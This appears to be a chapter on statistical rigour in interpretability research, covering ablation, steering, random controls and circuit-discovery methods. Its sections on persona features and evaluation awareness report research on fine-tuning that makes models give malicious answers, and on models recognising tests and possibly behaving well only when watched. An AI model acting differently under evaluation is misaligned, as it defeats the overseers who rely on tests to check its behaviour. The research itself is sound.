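- **Ablation** subtracts *z***d** from the model's activations on each token, where *z* is the feature's activation there and **d** is its direction. Some researchers set the feature to its average value instead of zero.
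- **Steering** adds *c***d** to the activations, usually at every token, where *c* is a strength she chooses.
- **Patching** copies the feature's activations from one run into another. For example, she could run the model on a sentence with a plural subject, then on the same sentence with a singular subject, using the feature's values from the plural run. If the model now prefers "are" to "is", the feature affects the choice of verb.

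Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the feature in prompts where the feature is normally active, while steering tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour. A feature can easily pass one test and fail the other.

### What the activations leave open

Suppose a model stores the same number *X* in two places, so that its activations are always (*X*, *X*), and its output depends only on the second copy. A feature that reads the first copy correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it doesn't affect the output. If the output instead depended only on the first copy, every prompt would produce the same activations and outputs, but changing the feature would have a large effect. No statistic computed from those activations and outputs can distinguish the two models.

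Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *F*(**h**) be the model's output when its activations are **h**. Choose a vector **k** that is perpendicular to every difference between the activations seen on the prompts, and define

*G*(**h**) = *F*(**h**) + **k** · (**h** − **h**₁),

where **h**₁ is the activations on one of the prompts. The extra term is zero on every prompt, so *F* and *G* give the same correlations, the same rank tests and the same probes. But if the researcher steers by **u**, the output of *G* changes by **k** · **u** more than the output of *F*. Unless **u** is a combination of the differences she has already seen, a suitable **k** can make this extra change any number at all. Her data then fix neither the size of the steering effect nor its sign.

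In their experiments, each group of prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences covered at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions. The theorem would rule out less with many varied prompts. But features that nearly always rise and fall together would still cause trouble, because the prompts would contain very little evidence about what happens when only one of the features changes.

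Fortunately, the researcher has the model itself. She can compute the gradient, ∇*F*, which shows how fast the output changes as the activations move in each direction. If an intervention changes the activations by **Δ**, its effect is approximately the average of

**Δ** · ∇*F*

over the prompts. In the example with two copies, the gradient is (0, 1) and the steering vector is (1, 0), so the predicted effect is correctly zero. One backward pass through the model per prompt gives the gradient for every feature in the layer.

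Guo and colleagues compared this gradient-based prediction with one from a linear probe on four combinations of model and SAE. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe was right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. The probe did so badly partly because it read only the last token. If a feature was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which was counted as wrong. In three of the four combinations, the gradient predicted a non-negligible effect for about 30% to 37% of the selected features where the probe predicted almost none.

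Gemma 2 9B's completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak" illustrates the problem. A statistical measure of importance selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much as ablating the first. The example was chosen after the main analysis because it showed the contrast clearly, so it doesn't indicate how common such cases are.

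The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient nearly always gave the right sign. At five times that strength, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. The gradient is therefore best for choosing which features to test. Scanning every feature for causal effects this way takes little compute, but the researcher still has to test the selected features on held-out prompts.

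### Ablating the strongest matches

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often a strongly matched feature has the expected effect. It used four SAEs, two on Pythia-160M and two on Pythia-410M, and split Wikipedia passages into three parts: 60% to train the SAEs, the next 20% to match each feature with a word, and the last 20% to test the match by ablation.

The paper matched features to the next token. If "city" follows 1 in 1,000 tokens in general but 1 in 20 tokens where a feature is active, the feature has an enrichment of 50 for "city". The paper accepted any enrichment above 4. To check the test, it tried four kinds of meaningless feature on each SAE: a random direction, the best feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with heavy noise added, and a feature that is almost never active. The test rejected all 16, but this was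 an easy check, as the paper notes, because none of them had an enrichment above 1.2, while the features that supplied the shuffled and noisy directions had enrichments of 137 to 187.

The paper then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and ablated them one at a time. If a feature helps the model predict "city", ablating it should raise the model's loss (its prediction error) more where "city" comes next than elsewhere. The score was

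*S* = (rise in loss before the matched word − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error.

A feature passed if *S* was above 1.96 and the loss before the matched word had risen. Of the 600 features, 191 could not be tested because their matched word was too rare in the final 20% of the text. More than half of these had matched "send" as the second half of "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the final 20%. Another four had no suitable control, which left 405 to test.

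Of those 405 features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The controls were features from the same layer with similar activity but a different matched word, tested on the original feature's word. The 0.5% slightly understates how often controls pass, because each feature had three controls and a majority of them had to pass. With one control per feature, 2% passed, about the rate expected by luck at a threshold of 1.96. By the same reasoning, luck accounts for at most about ten of the 183 features that passed. If the untestable features count as failures, the pass rate is 31%.

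The remaining features might have no specific effect, or the test might have missed it. To measure the test's sensitivity, the paper ablated the gradient of the matched word's logit, a direction that should affect the word. On the two SAEs for the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions. On the larger model, it detected 55% in one layer and 7% in the other, where ablation usually had the opposite of the intended effect. This check supports the test only for the smaller model, where 40% of the enriched features passed. Even there, the test could miss more than 10% of real features, because their effects may be weaker than those of a direction chosen for its influence on the word.

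When features were activated where they were normally inactive, 65% made their word easier to predict, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. In all, 70% passed at least one of the two tests. But the activation test was added to the original plan and had no matched controls, so some of those effects may not be specific to the feature.

The paper also changed its analysis after a first run, including the definition of a match and the ablation method. The first version found 46% against 7%, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on those changes. Very strong enrichment therefore seems to make a specific causal effect much more likely, but far from certain. These results cover only matches with single words, and a match with a broad behaviour such as failing at arithmetic could be less reliable.

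### Steering many features is another scan

Searching over many interventions can also produce false discoveries. Suppose a researcher steers a model with each of 1,000 features and asks it 44 questions each time. Whichever feature she uses, the model has a 2% chance of answering each question harmfully. The luckiest feature will typically produce five harmful answers, or 11%, and she may report that it controls harmfulness. On new questions, its rate will fall back to about 2%.

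As with correlations, a researcher can test the top candidates on held-out prompts and correct for the number tested. She can also steer with 1,000 random features, keep the highest score, and repeat this to get a null distribution, although few people will want to do that many runs. If she tries several steering strengths and reports the most effective one, she is searching over strengths as well as features, so she should choose the strength for the random features in the same way.

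The strength of an intervention also affects what a result means. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature that seemed to represent AI disclaimers, such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". When they asked the model about itself, 87.5% of its normal answers contained a disclaimer. Strongly suppressing the feature reduced the rate to 3%, as expected. But amplifying it also reduced the rate, to 34% at moderate strength and zero at high strength. At moderate strength, the model often wrote about contemplation and the nature of thought instead. A researcher who had tried only suppression would have thought the label was right.

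Many of the steered answers were also degraded. The usual check for repeated words flagged none of the 96 answers steered at the moderate strength, yet only 12 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of the 96 unsteered answers. If steering reduces a behaviour, the researcher should check that the model is still writing sensibly, because broken text contains less of most things, including disclaimers and correct answers.

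### Random directions of matched size

Large changes to a model's activations disrupt its output regardless of their direction. To show that an effect depends on a particular feature, the researcher has to compare it with the effects of other changes of the same size.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features, which they had labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write recipes and explain how to change a tyre when they suppressed any one feature at a moderate strength, but when they suppressed all three at that strength, it produced text with the right layout but no content, such as a soup recipe whose main ingredient was "Tomato Vc. 100+".

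They then steered with 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the length and direction of the activations about as much as the three features together. They searched the output for placeholder text like that in the recipe:

| Intervention | Answers with placeholder text |
|---|---|
| Three chosen features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| One of the three, at double strength | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
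| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

The difference is large, but the 72 answers are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only six prompts, two of which produced six of the seven cases. The three features also always acted together as a single direction. If we compare that direction with 50 random ones, the p-value can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02, however many answers we sample. The choice of measure matters too, because the detector checks for the kind of placeholder that appeared in the broken recipes.

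The other interventions also damaged the model's output. Random directions reduced the variety of its vocabulary by about a third. The sets of unrelated features made 8% to 54% of answers degenerate by the usual check, compared with 4% for the chosen three. So the experiment shows that the three features cause a distinctive kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage than the other interventions.

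I think unrelated features usually make a better comparison than random directions. A random direction may have little effect because the model rarely uses it, and almost any real feature would then look special by comparison. The best comparison features come from the same shortlist as the winning feature and have similar activity.

A comparison of two interventions can depend on how their sizes are matched. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) patched a fixed group of features to switch a model between "is" and "are". They calculated the features' activations with the SAE's own encoder and with a second method, then tested whether the resulting patches had the same effect. On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's patch switched the answer 175 times. When they scaled the other patch to the same overall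 length, it failed to switch the answer in 11 of those cases and switched it in one case where the encoder's patch had not. When they scaled it to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, the two patches agreed on every input.

A random control can be matched to the feature's intervention by length or by the change in output. Matching by length tests whether the feature affects the output more than a random intervention of the same length would. If the two are matched by the change in output instead, they disturb the output equally, so the comparison tests whether the feature's effect is concentrated on the behaviour. A researcher who claims that a feature controls one behaviour in particular needs both comparisons.

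### When ablation does nothing

Suppose the researcher ablates her best feature and the model still fails the same problems. This may only mean that the model stores the same information elsewhere. In the model that stores *X* twice, erasing one copy has no effect if the output depends on the other.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied small networks that track a running quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. Jiang trained a linear probe to read the quantity from a layer, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. In one network, the first probe's accuracy was 98.7% and the new probe's was 98.8%. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original.

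To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang kept training new probes and removing their directions until probes did no better than chance or the number of directions reached a limit. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one about permutations, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 5% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of it in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 4%. On the odd-or-even task, two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for random directions, although the procedure usually reached its limit before removing all the information.

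These comparisons match the number of directions but not how much of the variation in activations they account for. A probe's direction often accounts for far more than a random one, so some of the damage may come from general disruption. But for single directions, Jiang included random controls that accounted for a similar amount of variation, and intervening on these did almost no harm.

A large drop in accuracy after ablation can also be misleading. In a task about nested brackets, removing one direction reduced a network's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. The network evidently depended on that direction, but removing it had not removed the information. In an odd-or-even task, Jiang removed essentially all the information that a linear probe could find in one network, and the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear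 form of the information, or it may not have needed the information in that layer.

SAE features often have near-copies, and the model may be able to use one in place of another. The three features in the Qwen3 experiment behaved somewhat like this, since the model could manage with any one of them removed but not with all three removed. If ablating one feature has no detectable effect, the researcher can check whether other features still predict the behaviour, then ablate the whole group and compare the effect with that of ablating an equally large group of unrelated features. She should also report a confidence interval for the effect, because an ablation on 20 prompts could easily miss a ten-point change in the failure rate.

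If the interval is narrow and close to zero, the result refutes the claim that the model needs this feature on these prompts. The feature may still be one of several ways the model represents something it does need. In the GPT-2 scan, ablating the "keys" feature also did not improve accuracy, but there the researchers had much stronger evidence of a confound.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o with an SAE of 2.1 million features. They narrowed the features down in stages:

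1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They averaged the ranking over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

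The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotes from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Adding it made GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

The team was right to choose the steering strength by coherence, because choosing the strength that produced the most misalignment would have inflated the result. But they used the same 44 prompts to rank the features, select them by steering and measure the final effects, so the winner's curse must inflate the scores somewhat. The description of the steering method also includes no comparison with random directions. The 1,000 shortlisted features provide a rough comparison, since the team steered with all of them at the same strength. Publishing the full spread of their scores would show how far the top ten stood out.

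Several results don't depend on those prompts. When the team ranked the features by their activations on the fine-tuning examples instead, the toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 75, though two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting all the datasets of incorrect advice and worse at predicting nearly all the correct ones. This fits the team's explanation that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the feature because a stronger feature reduces the training loss. A feature that ranked highly on the 44 prompts only by luck would be unlikely to pass either test.

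### The same experiment on open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models and added a random control. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that a feature that simply responds to medical text would not stand out. They read the descriptions of the 200 features that rose or fell most in each field and chose about 30 per model, preferring those about jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar topics.

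They steered the well-behaved models with these features and sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions. For comparison, they steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool.

| Model | Features chosen | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Average rate, chosen features | Average rate, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | – | – |
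| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Sampling luck can't explain rates this high. The results for random features also show that steering with just any feature whose activation changed during fine-tuning doesn't have the same effect. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because the team tried extra strengths on promising ones and reported the strength with the most misalignment, but this advantage is far too small to explain the gap. Testing on only eight questions is a more serious limitation, since a feature could affect answers to these questions more than answers to others.

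Descriptions were useful here, though I argued earlier that they should count for very little once a scan has found its best match. They were useful because Vetter and colleagues read them before steering, to decide what to test. Steering could then prove the descriptions wrong, and it did for about 80% of the chosen features.

The size of the change in a feature's activation did not predict how much misalignment the feature caused when steered. This agrees with Guo and colleagues, and it means a shortlist based on activations may leave out features with larger effects. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it. The features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently correct the misaligned versions of those models across fields.

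Other features that fine-tuning had weakened could correct the models just as well. Adding a feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers in the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B from 23% to under 2%. So a feature that removes misalignment did not necessarily cause it. To attribute the misalignment to a persona feature, it helps to show that the feature can both induce and remove misalignment in the same model, with random controls for each effect. This study used random features only to test whether steering could induce misalignment.

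### Features for evaluation awareness

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only in tests could be dangerous in use. Anthropic's researchers examined this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model became more aware of evaluations during its later training, and that SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", activated more often. The researchers then steered along these features.

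Like the rise in persona features, the rise in activity doesn't show that the features affect behaviour. Steering can show that, but the result would be hard to interpret. If the model behaves worse when the researchers suppress the features, it may have been behaving well because it recognised a test. But any change of that size to its activations might weaken its safety training, and a feature for "AI safety" may also represent acting safely, a concept involved in good behaviour whether or not the model is being tested.

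Suppressing unrelated features by a matched amount would test whether general disruption explains the result. To separate the other two explanations, the researchers could suppress the original features on realistic prompts that the model doesn't take for tests. If the model behaves worse there too, suppression does more than hide the signs of a test.

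## Searching for circuits

Ablating or steering one feature can show that it affects a behaviour, but most behaviours depend on many components working together. Researchers therefore search for circuits, which are sets of components that can carry out a behaviour on their own. These searches score components by their causal effects, so correlation with the behaviour alone isn't enough to include one. But there are far more possible circuits than features, and quite different circuits can fit the same behaviour equally well.

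### How the search scores and prunes connections

The search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and each layer's block of neurons, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

In the Greater-Than task, a standard test case, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73. To score an edge, the researcher also runs the model on a corrupted prompt that says 1901 instead of 1973, so that almost any number would do. She then repeats the original run but replaces the signal on that one edge with the signal from the corrupted run. The edge's score is

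*S* = *Y*(corrupted signal on this edge) − *Y*(original run),

where *Y* is the probability of numbers above 73 minus the probability of the others. If the edge carried information about the year, *Y* should fall.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three main ways to get from such effects to a circuit:

- **ACDC** works through the edges and permanently removes those whose replacement barely changes the output. Each test takes place in a model that has already lost the earlier edges.
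- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates all the scores at once, because testing every edge separately takes too much compute. It multiplies the difference between the original and corrupted signals by the gradient of *Y*. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which copes better with nonlinear steps. The researcher then averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.
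- **Edge masking** gives every edge an adjustable weight and trains all the weights together, so that the circuit stays close to the full model while using few edges.

The researcher measures the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals on all edges outside the circuit and comparing the resulting output with the full model's.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, a search that kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges for the Greater-Than task. There are about 10^210 ways to choose that many edges. ACDC scores edges one at a time, but its result is a claim about a whole subset, so every possible subset counts as a candidate.

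### How many prompts it takes to rule out luck

Suppose a model has 30,000 edges and the researcher wants a circuit of 300. There are about 10^728 candidates. She scores faithfulness from 0 to 1 on each prompt and wants to know a circuit's average to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If she chose the circuit beforehand, Asiaee gives the number of prompts she needs as

*n* = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²,

where ε is the margin and δ the permitted chance of error. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 740 prompts.

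Now suppose she wants the same accuracy for every candidate at once, so that whichever circuit the search picks, its score can be trusted. By the union bound, which is the reasoning behind Bonferroni, she replaces δ with δ/*K* for *K* candidates:

*n* = ln(2*K*/δ) / 2ε².

The number of ways to choose *k* edges from *m* is at most (e*m*/*k*)^*k*, where e is about 2.718. Here that bound is 271.8^300, whose natural logarithm is about 1,682. Adding ln(2/δ), about 3.7, and dividing by 0.005 gives about 337,000 prompts.

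By the same formula, a scan of 24,576 single features needs about 2,800 prompts. If the circuit could contain any number of edges, there would be 2^30,000 candidates and the bound would be about 4.2 million prompts. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so miscounting single features hardly changes it. The logarithm helps much less with circuits, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

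The bound requires independent prompts from a single distribution and a score with fixed limits. Logit differences have no such limits, so she would have to clip them. Under these conditions, the bound holds however the search chooses among the candidates.

The formula is also very pessimistic. Two circuits that share 299 of their 300 edges will usually have almost the same faithfulness, so their errors tend to occur together, but the union bound adds the error probabilities as if the errors never overlapped. Most of the 10^728 candidates are subsets that no sensible search would return. The formula also allows for scores that vary as much as possible, and Asiaee's betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in experiments where the scores varied less.

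The researcher can search on one set of prompts and measure the chosen circuit on about 740 new ones, so she doesn't need to collect 337,000. If she runs the search with 30 seeds and uses the new prompts to pick the best of the 30 circuits, she needs about 1,420 of them.

### Testing a proposed circuit

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations of a circuit into statistical tests:

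- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do the task as well as the model, so each should outperform the other on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of them.
- **Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. The null hypothesis is that, across prompts, the score of the model without the circuit is independent of the full model's score. A permutation test checks this.
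- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. For each edge, the test measures how much the circuit's score changes when that edge is removed. For comparison, it adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new edges, which presumably do nothing. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's own edge matters more than 90% of these random ones. Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

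They tried the tests on six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from earlier studies of trained models. The circuits for Greater-Than and for indirect object identification (IOI), the task with two named people, were in GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits were in much smaller models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

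| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that it failed the minimality test, with fewer than half of its edges standing out from the random ones.

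The equivalence test is strict because it ignores the size of the difference between circuit and model. The IOI circuit outperformed the model on 24% of prompts and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%, but a circuit that scored very slightly lower on every prompt would also fail. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they fail to reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely with less data. The induction dataset had only 40 passages of text, so the induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because the test lacked power. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often either test misses a real departure from the null hypothesis.

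Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal.

### Comparing with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also set an easier standard, which a circuit meets if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size, and drew 100 for each comparison. To pass at the 5% level, the real circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them.

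The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits beat random ones containing 30%. This shows that the circuits aren't arbitrary subsets, but even large random circuits are easy to beat. If a behaviour needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability, it will contain all 100 only about once in 38,000 tries. A circuit can therefore beat nearly all of these random circuits just by including every edge the behaviour needs. Random circuits of the same size are even easier to beat, since a random 300 of 30,000 edges would share only about three with a 300-edge circuit.

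A random circuit also wasn't selected by a search. If an algorithm chose the real circuit for its faithfulness, a fairer comparison is the best circuit the same algorithm finds in a network with random weights.

Shi and colleagues then removed circuits from the model instead of running them alone. Removing any of the four natural circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size made of the model's other edges. But for IOI and Greater-Than, replacing every signal in the model with its corrupted version did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This didn't happen when they replaced signals with zeros. Damage from removal alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality, because it depends so much on what replaces the signals.

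Later work still uses random comparisons. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. When only a chosen set of 79 heads could operate normally, the model's margin on one kind of label fell by 0.28 from its usual 0.55. It fell by 0.65 with a random set of about the same size from the same layers, and by 0.69 with no heads operating normally. The chosen heads clearly matter, but beating the random set is an easy test because that set did hardly better than no heads. The paper found no small, minimal circuit and describes populations of heads instead.

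### Can faithfulness pick the better circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness score. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-masking method with 30 seeds each, and made all the circuits for a task the same size. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model (for Greater-Than, how often the answer was a valid year).

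On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness gave worse answers in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average gap in those pairs was only one or two percentage points. With 100 test prompts, a single prompt can account for a one-point difference, so many of these reversals could be noise. The two measures can also disagree harmlessly, because a small change in probabilities sometimes flips an answer and a larger one sometimes doesn't.

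The results with other replacement signals are harder to dismiss. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made equal-sized variants of the published Greater-Than circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. When they measured faithfulness with zeros on the excluded edges, the worse of two variants scored higher 53% of the time, by an average of 26 points. When they used signals from other prompts instead, this happened 4% of the time.

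Their explanation is that replacing the excluded signals also changes the inputs to the edges that remain, so a circuit may score well because it still works with the replacements. For 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts, they restored random selections of the excluded signals to their normal values. The largest selections covered about 80% of the components that receive such signals, and the smallest about 5%. In 96 cases, at least one restoration made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness for both the old and new prompts. In 60 cases, one of the smallest restorations was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so it would help to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking.

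Of the older circuits in their results, the published IOI circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of test prompts, but the docstring circuit did so on only 34%.

### How much the circuit changes

Shi and colleagues' tests take the circuit as given. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the circuit would change with other prompts or settings. They ran EAP-IG on three tasks in three language models, each time with 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

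The average index was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, the average rose to 0.79. The bootstrap may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit would change with fresh prompts, perhaps because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

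Part of the instability arises because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When the team measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, an edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the average. Even if the two are equal, 100 independent prompts are enough to estimate the average with a standard error of 10%. But the search uses these averages to include or exclude each edge, so small errors can easily change the decision for edges near the cutoff.

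The settings had even larger effects. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges and another returned 10. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they used as replacement signals. The Jaccard index was 0.086, which means the circuits shared three edges. Yet they were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts. On IOI, two circuits shared just one edge, but these look more like failed searches than rival explanations, because every IOI circuit in this comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

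*Certified Circuits* (2026) builds the resampling into the search. It reruns any discovery method on many random subsamples and marks each component as in, out or undecided. The "in" and "out" marks are guaranteed to stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied how common the tokens were and ran three extractions per condition. The circuits differed, but edges that appeared only in the circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones. In four of the five models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so most of the variation was in edges that the circuits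 hardly needed.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found different circuits for the two rules.

They also warn about the common shortcut of keeping every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the search selected. The shortcut raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points because it tests a much larger circuit than the one the researcher reports.

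### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Some disagreement between circuits would remain even with unlimited prompts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement using networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed.

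Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each one, the team looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by an edge that does nothing, and XOR is easy to reproduce because it has only four combinations of inputs. The number of explanations fell when the team trained networks to compute several gates at once, up to about four, but it rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. These are undercounts, because the team skipped the densest circuits.

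They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, so we don't know whether language models have as many rival explanations. Language models have far more components than these networks, but they must also produce far more behaviours correctly.

### Two pathways to the same answer

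A problem is non-identifiable when several incompatible answers fit equally well, however much data there is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so *A* = *X* and *B* = *X*, and the output is

*Y* = *A* or *B*.

The output always equals the input, and either node would be enough to produce it. A circuit can contain *A*, *B*, both or neither, and the researcher tests it by setting any excluded node to 0. These are the outputs:

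| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, but *A* set to 1 | *X* = 0, but *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* and *B* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with *B* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, three circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally small, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. A method like ACDC would keep whichever of the two it tests second, because removing the first changes nothing, and the other then has to stay.

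Testing on more prompts will eventually expose a circuit that matched the model on 20 prompts by chance, but it can't decide between the tied circuits. The circuit with only *A* has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so it would make no mistakes even on a million prompts. A proof wouldn't decide between them either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably stay within a set tolerance of the model's output over whole continuous regions of inputs. Such a proof removes any doubt about untested inputs in those regions, but two different circuits could both have one.

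The last two columns of the table do distinguish the circuits. When *X* is 0 and the researcher sets *A* to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* still outputs 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under every intervention. These interventions amount to patching, since each node would have had the value 1 in a run with *X* = 1.

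Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, since each explanation must still pass all the earlier tests. How far the number falls depends on how well the new interventions distinguish between the remaining explanations. Suitable interventions were easy to choose here because the two pathways were known in advance, but in a language model a backup pathway may operate only on certain prompts.

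Patching also supported more than one explanation of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues proposed two algorithms for computing XOR, looked for neurons that could be carrying out each step, and used patching to check every match. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Whether the tie matters depends on what the researcher claims. The first two columns prove that *A* is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but she would be wrong to say that the network computes its answer through *A* and not through *B*.

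## Reporting the search and deciding what the result can support

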